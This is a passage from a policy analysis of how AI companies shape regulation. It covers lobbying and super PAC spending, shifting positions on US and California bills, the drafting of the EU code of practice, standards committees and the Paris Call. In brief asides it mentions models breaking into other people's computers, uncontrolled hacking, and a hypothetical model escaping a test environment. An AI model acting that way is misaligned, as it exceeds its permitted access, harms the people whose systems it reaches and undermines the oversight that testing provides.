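Social media posts are not binding, however, and none of the proposals described above limits how fast companies may improve their models. The FRONTIER Act could suspend a particular model that posed an imminent danger, but steady acceleration with no obvious emergency would not meet that condition. OpenAI's September statement comes closest to calling for a limit. Lehane wrote that governments should set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and that meeting them should take priority over gains in capability, but he did not say who would enforce them.

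Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. In its June plan, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can cooperate on safety, but the cooperation it mentions is sharing information about threats, tests and incidents. An agreement to slow down would need much more legal protection than sharing information does.

Congress seemed unlikely to act soon. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). When the government is this reluctant, an executive can call for a slowdown without much risk of getting one. The calls may still be sincere, but OpenAI's pause of some of its own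 training is much better evidence of sincerity.

### Money on both sides

The best-known campaign group on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates). It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Its positions included overriding state AI laws without replacing them with an equivalent federal standard.

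By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, and it and its affiliates had a little over $20 million left. These amounts add up to only about half of the sum it launched with, so donors may never have paid some of what they promised. The group had raised nothing in the previous quarter. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected.

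Leading the Future's largest known target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. The group spent $8.2 million against him and he lost, but the winner also supports "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending and Bores's defeat may still discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

Supporters of regulation have spent at least as much. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI, had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Public First has since given $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener,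 who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

The $48 million and $28.4 million figures are not directly comparable, because one covers a whole movement and the other a single group. Neither appears to include the super PACs Meta set up in 2025. The totals still suggest that the side favouring regulation no longer has far less money than its opponents, as it did when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Leading the Future says it does not simply oppose regulation. It has supported more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, and told Curi that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and about forty times as much opposing the sponsor of a law that OpenAI says it supports.

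Brockman donated his own money, so OpenAI can fairly say that his donations did not represent company policy. That distinction is less convincing for Lehane. Hashim and Irwin report that he helped to found Leading the Future, and he also wrote the September statement in which OpenAI endorsed strict new laws. He might have changed his mind after the summer's incidents, or OpenAI might have been trying to influence legislators through both the group and the statement.

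Lobbying filings are less useful than campaign records for identifying companies' positions, because American filings list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not whether the company wanted to strengthen a bill or defeat it. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Most of Meta's total probably had little to do with frontier models.

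### Whether ideas of safety shape the demands

A company's definition of safety seems to strongly influence which risks it asks governments to regulate. Anthropic's June framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. OpenAI's covers almost the same risks but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of these risks also appear in the companies' own safety frameworks. Neither company asked Congress to block models that discriminate or that make lonely people dependent on them.

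There are two exceptions. Anthropic wants the law to cover cyberattacks and OpenAI wants it to cover loss of control, but neither Anthropic's voluntary framework nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for the risk in question. The companies may see these risks as problems that no company can solve alone. Still, it would be more reassuring if they had also added the thresholds, which they could do without waiting for Congress.

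The companies also accept laws that set a lower threshold for disaster than they might choose themselves. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the one in Anthropic's draft bill is very similar. But both bills cover only certain kinds of incident. For example, neither would apply if a chatbot recommended an adult's dose of painkiller to the parents of thousands of toddlers.

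A company's definition of AI safety is a poor guide to how strict a law it will accept. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic named nearly the same dangers but disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a release. In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had frameworks that covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, yet Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic cautiously accepted it. Musk supported the bill, but his company xAI later published one of the weaker frameworks. He was also suing OpenAI at the time, so he may have had another reason to support a law that burdened it.

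Companies have also changed which laws they support while their concerns stayed the same. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026, OpenAI was backing four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse, and said recent progress in AI had made it reconsider. OpenAI worried about severe misuse and loss of control throughout these years.

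Anthropic also changed its position. In 2024 it asked California to give up enforcement that came before any harm, and in 2026 it asked Congress to allow models to be blocked before release. Amodei's explanation is plausible, because testers know far more about dangerous capabilities now than they did in 2024. But the October draft partly reversed the June position, even though nobody had found AI to be safer in those four months.

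Other influences fit these changes better. In 2023, regulation was popular in Washington and OpenAI had a large lead, so a licensing requirement might have kept out smaller rivals. By 2025, the Trump administration wanted less regulation and OpenAI had strong competitors. In 2026, both companies had models that broke into other people's computers, and many of their employees were alarmed. Anthropic had also experienced conflict with the government. A company's idea of safety probably determines the subject of the law it asks for, while its commercial and political position has more influence on how much power that law gives the government.

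### Whether talk of extreme risk serves companies

Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader, told the Associated Press that attention to unproven threats puts Silicon Valley "in a more comfortable position" than arguments about mass surveillance, AI in warfare, models that hack without control or the environmental effects of data centres. A law on surveillance or companion chatbots might affect products on sale today, while a law against human extinction would not.

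Shoker objected to the risks the companies chose to talk about, and their replies did not really address this. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its pause in training and said people wanted to know that companies were developing AI safely. Both statements were true, but Shoker had not accused either company of opposing all regulation.

The companies' proposals contain better evidence against her argument. Anthropic published a plan for job losses alongside its safety framework in June. Amodei's essay also called for rules to hold people accountable for fully autonomous weapons and warned that existing law does not deal with mass surveillance by AI. Anthropic had risked a lot of government business over those two subjects, so it can hardly have been using the risk of extinction to avoid discussing them. It is also strange that Shoker lists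 uncontrolled hacking, since it is now one of the main reasons the companies give for regulation.

Her argument is stronger for harms to ordinary users. In September, OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, a California bill that would require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots. This was a real concession on a present harm, but it would have meant more a year earlier. By the time OpenAI endorsed the bill, California's legislature had already passed it, Florida had sued OpenAI over harm to children, and ChatGPT had many of the protections.

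Both companies would leave child protection to the states. This is odd if their main objection to state laws is having to comply with fifty different sets of rules, because child-safety rules also vary between states and affect far more of a company's daily business. One explanation is that few members of Congress want to vote to override a law that protects children. States would lose much of their power over the harms that are central in company frameworks but keep it over the peripheral ones.

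Researchers call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Companies can do this by asking for rules so expensive that small rivals cannot follow them, or by keeping the rules weak. Critics often accuse AI companies of the first, particularly since Altman called for licences in 2023.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly about regulatory capture that led to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 said companies can gain influence through agenda-setting, and 13 named direct advocacy. Agenda-setting means deciding which problems people discuss, so Shoker's complaint is close to what most of these experts described. Seventeen interviews cannot show how often capture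 happens or whether it changed any particular law.

The 2026 proposals look more like the kind of capture that weakens regulation than the kind that keeps competitors out. A start-up would be exempt from nearly all of these rules until it had a very large computing budget, so they would do little to keep new companies out of the market. They could still do so indirectly, for example if investors avoided companies that were about to cross a threshold. But the parts of Anthropic's draft that helped Anthropic most weakened regulation, by allowing evaluators to work without licences, making court orders difficult to obtain and limiting what states could do.

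A company's executives can believe that AI might kill everyone and still prefer a weak regulator to a strong one, because they trust their own judgement more than the government's. If so, their warnings are sincere and also serve the company's interests. Legislators can take the warnings seriously and write the licensing rules themselves, without having to decide whether the executives are sincere.

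## How industry takes part in standards and codes of practice

A law can require a company to manage the risks of its models without specifying which risks or what counts as managing them. Governments often leave these details to codes of practice and technical standards, which companies help to write. The decisions of the little-known committees that do this work can matter as much as the wording of the law.

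### Four compulsory risks in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and prove its compliance another way.

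The code's main safety requirement began as a company practice. Each signatory must write a safety framework, as sixteen companies had already promised to do at Seoul. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also often requires signatories to adopt "at least the state of the art". Frontier developers largely set the state of the art, so if one company develops a better test, its rivals may have to adopt it. The standard could also fall if all the leading companies began to test less.

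Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025. They published three drafts and a final version, and the list of risks changed considerably across these versions.

| Version | Main list of risks | Discrimination and other rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Discrimination on the main list |
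| Second draft, December 2024 | Included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination on the main list, other rights in a weaker category |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation | All optional |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must look for such risks and decide whether they are systemic |

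The six risks in the first row come from a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Automated AI research was later dropped from the list, even though several companies treat it as a central risk. The drafters may have regarded it as one route to loss of control.

Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out that the third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one. Under that draft, a company had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The final version partly reversed this. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must compile a list of possible risks from broad categories that include fundamental rights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says companies must identify systemic risks beyond the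 four they must always assess.

In practice, the code still treats the two groups of risks very differently. A company must assess whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, even if it is confident that the answer is no. If the same model ranks women's job applications below men's, the company has to consider whether this is a systemic risk, but it may decide that the problem isn't specific to advanced models because older ones do the same, in which case it would have no further duty under this part of the code.

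A company's choice of risks also limits what outsiders can check. In a joint letter about the third draft, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society groups warned that external assessors would examine only the risks a company had selected. Businesses that build products on the company's model might also not receive information about the risks the company had left out.

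### Who had access to the drafters

About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, but not on equal terms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that companies developing general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitations.

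Some 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, did not receive the minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

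Google complained to the European Commission in January 2025 that other participants in the process "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a company that can question the drafters directly needs fewer representatives to have influence.

There are good reasons to consult developers separately. They know which tests they can run and how long the tests take, and they may not want to discuss security weaknesses in front of their rivals. Those reasons don't explain why the other participants could not read even a summary of what the companies had asked for.

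The consultants who helped to organise the process also had ties to the industry. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the Commission's AI Office. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. This is less influential than drafting, although a summary can leave out an inconvenient point. In an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

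### Whether companies changed the text

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk in the code of practice. The change then appeared in the code's third draft.

The papers show that both companies wanted discrimination off the compulsory list. Their wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. But the papers are weaker evidence that the companies caused the change, because the drafters also had a legal reason to make it.

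CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains and disputes the apparent reason for not treating discrimination as a systemic risk. The drafters seem to have read the AI Act as covering only risks caused by "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination is not a systemic risk, because even an old, weak model can discriminate between job applicants. CDT replies that the Act's introductory text names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Both arguments are reasonable, regardless of who makes them.

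The drafters' own views may have mattered too. Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who led the work, has warned for years about catastrophic risks from AI, and he may not have needed lobbying to put weapons and loss of control first.

Researchers would need the drafters' notes or the minutes of the company workshops to show that companies changed the text. These records could show why the drafters moved the entry on discrimination and who else had asked them to. Researchers would also need a full list of the companies' requests, including those the drafters refused, because if companies ask for many changes, some will match changes the drafters would have made anyway.

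Such records would also help to separate influence from expertise. If a company shows that a proposed test gives unreliable results, and outside scientists can confirm it, drafters who drop the test are using the company's expertise. If the company's main argument is that it will otherwise refuse to sign, the drafters are giving in to its bargaining power, which is large when a code is voluntary. One civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign.

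Industry's influence on the copyright rules seems to have come more from bargaining power. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have committed companies to "prohibiting copyright-infringing uses" of their models in their terms. The third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. A participant who worked on AI governance said the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright rules could cost the companies a great deal of money, and the dispute did not depend on facts that only their engineers knew.

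The companies did not get everything they wanted. After the third draft, Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, still described the work as "off track". The code kept manipulation as a risk that signatories must cover, which led OpenAI, after dropping persuasion from its own framework, to cover manipulation again.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an account by a participant in the drafting. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon also signed. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

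Meta refused to sign the final EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had made a similar complaint about the second draft, calling it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The final version had dropped some of the most prescriptive rules on safety frameworks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

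xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the code harmful to innovation. It still has to meet the Act's duties on copyright and transparency, but cannot use the code to show that it does.

xAI's choice is informative because the company had scored poorly on safety in outside assessments. It could accept compulsory assessment of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation more easily than rules on the data it trains on. This suggests that the safety chapter does not ask for much that a frontier developer finds commercially painful, or at least that xAI did not expect it to.

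The Commission could reduce companies' freedom to choose by giving the code "general validity" across the EU through a further legal act. In February 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry partly into how the Commission is deciding whether to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026).

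### The committee that writes the AI Act's standards

The AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. This partly defends the code, since a hiring tool discriminates against someone only when an employer uses it. But the employer's software supplier may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the underlying model.

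If a supplier of high-risk systems follows a harmonised standard, the law will presume that it complies with the corresponding rules. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, and the Commission reviews the results. EU harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. In JTC 21, engineers also have to decide how a company should measure and reduce unfairness.

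CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

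Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, and Amazon had two. Corporate Europe Observatory counted corporations and consultancies together and concluded that business held a 55% majority. It saw no reason to expect bias in what people reported about themselves, but consultants who sell advice on the AI Act clearly have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee.

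In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission counted more than 200 experts and acknowledged that most participants came from industry, which it called a "functional feature" of technical standards. But a year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that the committee launched in March 2025.

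The two majorities may be compatible. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, 62% of the Observatory's own list would come from outside the corporations. The membership may also have changed in the meantime. Outsiders cannot check because the results are on an internal platform. In any case, who a consultant's clients are matters more than whether the consultant is labelled independent.

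Headcounts also don't show how companies can work through the national standards bodies, which vote on the drafts. A multinational can join the body in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. These delegates must present their national body's agreed position, but they can choose how firmly to argue for it.

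Smaller groups have some influence. An association of small businesses chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the work on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund both, as well as consumer and environmental groups.

The work is also late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) defended a faster procedure, which they called exceptional and temporary. A new drafting group helps to finish the texts, and a draft that does well in public consultation can skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation are then left for the next version. If a disability charity found a serious flaw during the consultation, companies might start using the standard before anyone corrected it.

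The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry into the committee on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that it reviews the standards properly. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

AI companies often advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025. An outside auditor checks that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews for AI. Without such a system, a company could easily forget to test a new product.

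The certificate does not show that any model is safe. A certified company may follow all its procedures, and its chatbot may still tell a parent to give a toddler the adult dose of a painkiller. The standard also does not set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies wanted the EU to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the European one. After more than a year of dispute, the committee agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where European law required.

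The Commission then ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose, partly because of how it defines risk. The AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the standard defines risk from the organisation's point of view. Under that definition, a company could weigh an applicant's risk of unfair rejection against its own chance of profit.

This episode is better evidence about corporate influence than the headcount, because people in the process described what the companies wanted and the Commission gave reasons for refusing it. The companies had an advantage because they had helped to write the starting text, but the law limited what they could gain from that advantage.

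### Company frameworks compared with older standards

Other international standards deal more directly with risk, such as ISO 31000 on risk management in general, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI and ISO 14971 on medical devices. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, compares such standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

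ISO 31000 and the company frameworks differ most in how companies find risks. ISO 31000 sets out a process for finding them, which covers possible effects on individuals and vulnerable groups as well as the limits of the organisation's knowledge. The company frameworks mostly start with a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that followed ISO 31000 properly could hardly overlook emotional dependence on chatbots or wrong medical advice, though it might still decide to accept those risks.

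The standards also connect the decision to a level of risk, which depends on how likely and how severe a harm would be. Aviation has an unusually clear limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI frameworks usually set capability thresholds instead. They rarely explain how a test score translates into a probability of harm, or whether a "critical" cyber risk is as bad as a "critical" biological one.

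AI developers cannot directly copy the aviation rule because engineers can estimate how often a part fails from long records of similar parts, and nobody has such records for AI-assisted pandemics. A made-up probability would look more rigorous than a description in words but be no more reliable. Companies could still explain why they chose a threshold and how uncertain they are, which Ziosi and colleagues found they seldom do.

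The frameworks also use methods that are ahead of the standards. They include early-warning tests that trigger deeper ones, staged releases and, at some companies, testing by outsiders. Some developers also give a model extra tools during a test. General standards rarely cover such methods, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years, by which time a frontier model is long obsolete. The best argument for having AI companies on standards committees is that few others have used these methods on the strongest models.

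Ziosi and colleagues compared documents and did not examine whether the companies followed them. Several of them work at organisations that campaign for stricter risk management or develop standards, so they could be expected to favour combining the two approaches, but doing so is sensible.

### Government institutes narrow their remit

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. The British institute planned to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of human control. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested models from both companies.

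In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the government at the same time, and OpenAI signed one in July.

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the industry's main government contact for testing. Its priorities were "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the assessment of foreign AI systems. The department also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

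Both governments adopted a list of risks close to the one in company frameworks. Companies may have welcomed this, but there is little sign that they asked either government to drop other risks. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organisations that urged Congress to make the original American institute permanent. Politics is a better explanation. The Trump administration associated work on bias with censorship, and the British government wanted to present AI mainly as a source of growth.

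The agreements let government scientists test a model themselves, a chance that standards committees lack. However, the agreements are voluntary, and neither institute can block a release under them. A company that dislikes an institute's questions could stop cooperating, so the institutes have some reason to keep developers happy.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Shared alerts could be valuable because if one company's model learns to escape from a common type of test environment, its rivals need to know within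 days.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It also leaves open who decides when outside testing is appropriate, so a company could skip it for a model it considered routine. Two months earlier, OpenAI had called for shared rules on when developers should slow down or stop. The Paris Call contains no such rule, even though OpenAI and one of its main rivals both signed it.

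The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google had already signed the EU code, which has more detailed requirements, so the missing signature is only weak evidence that Google takes less care. Meta did not sign the EU code either.
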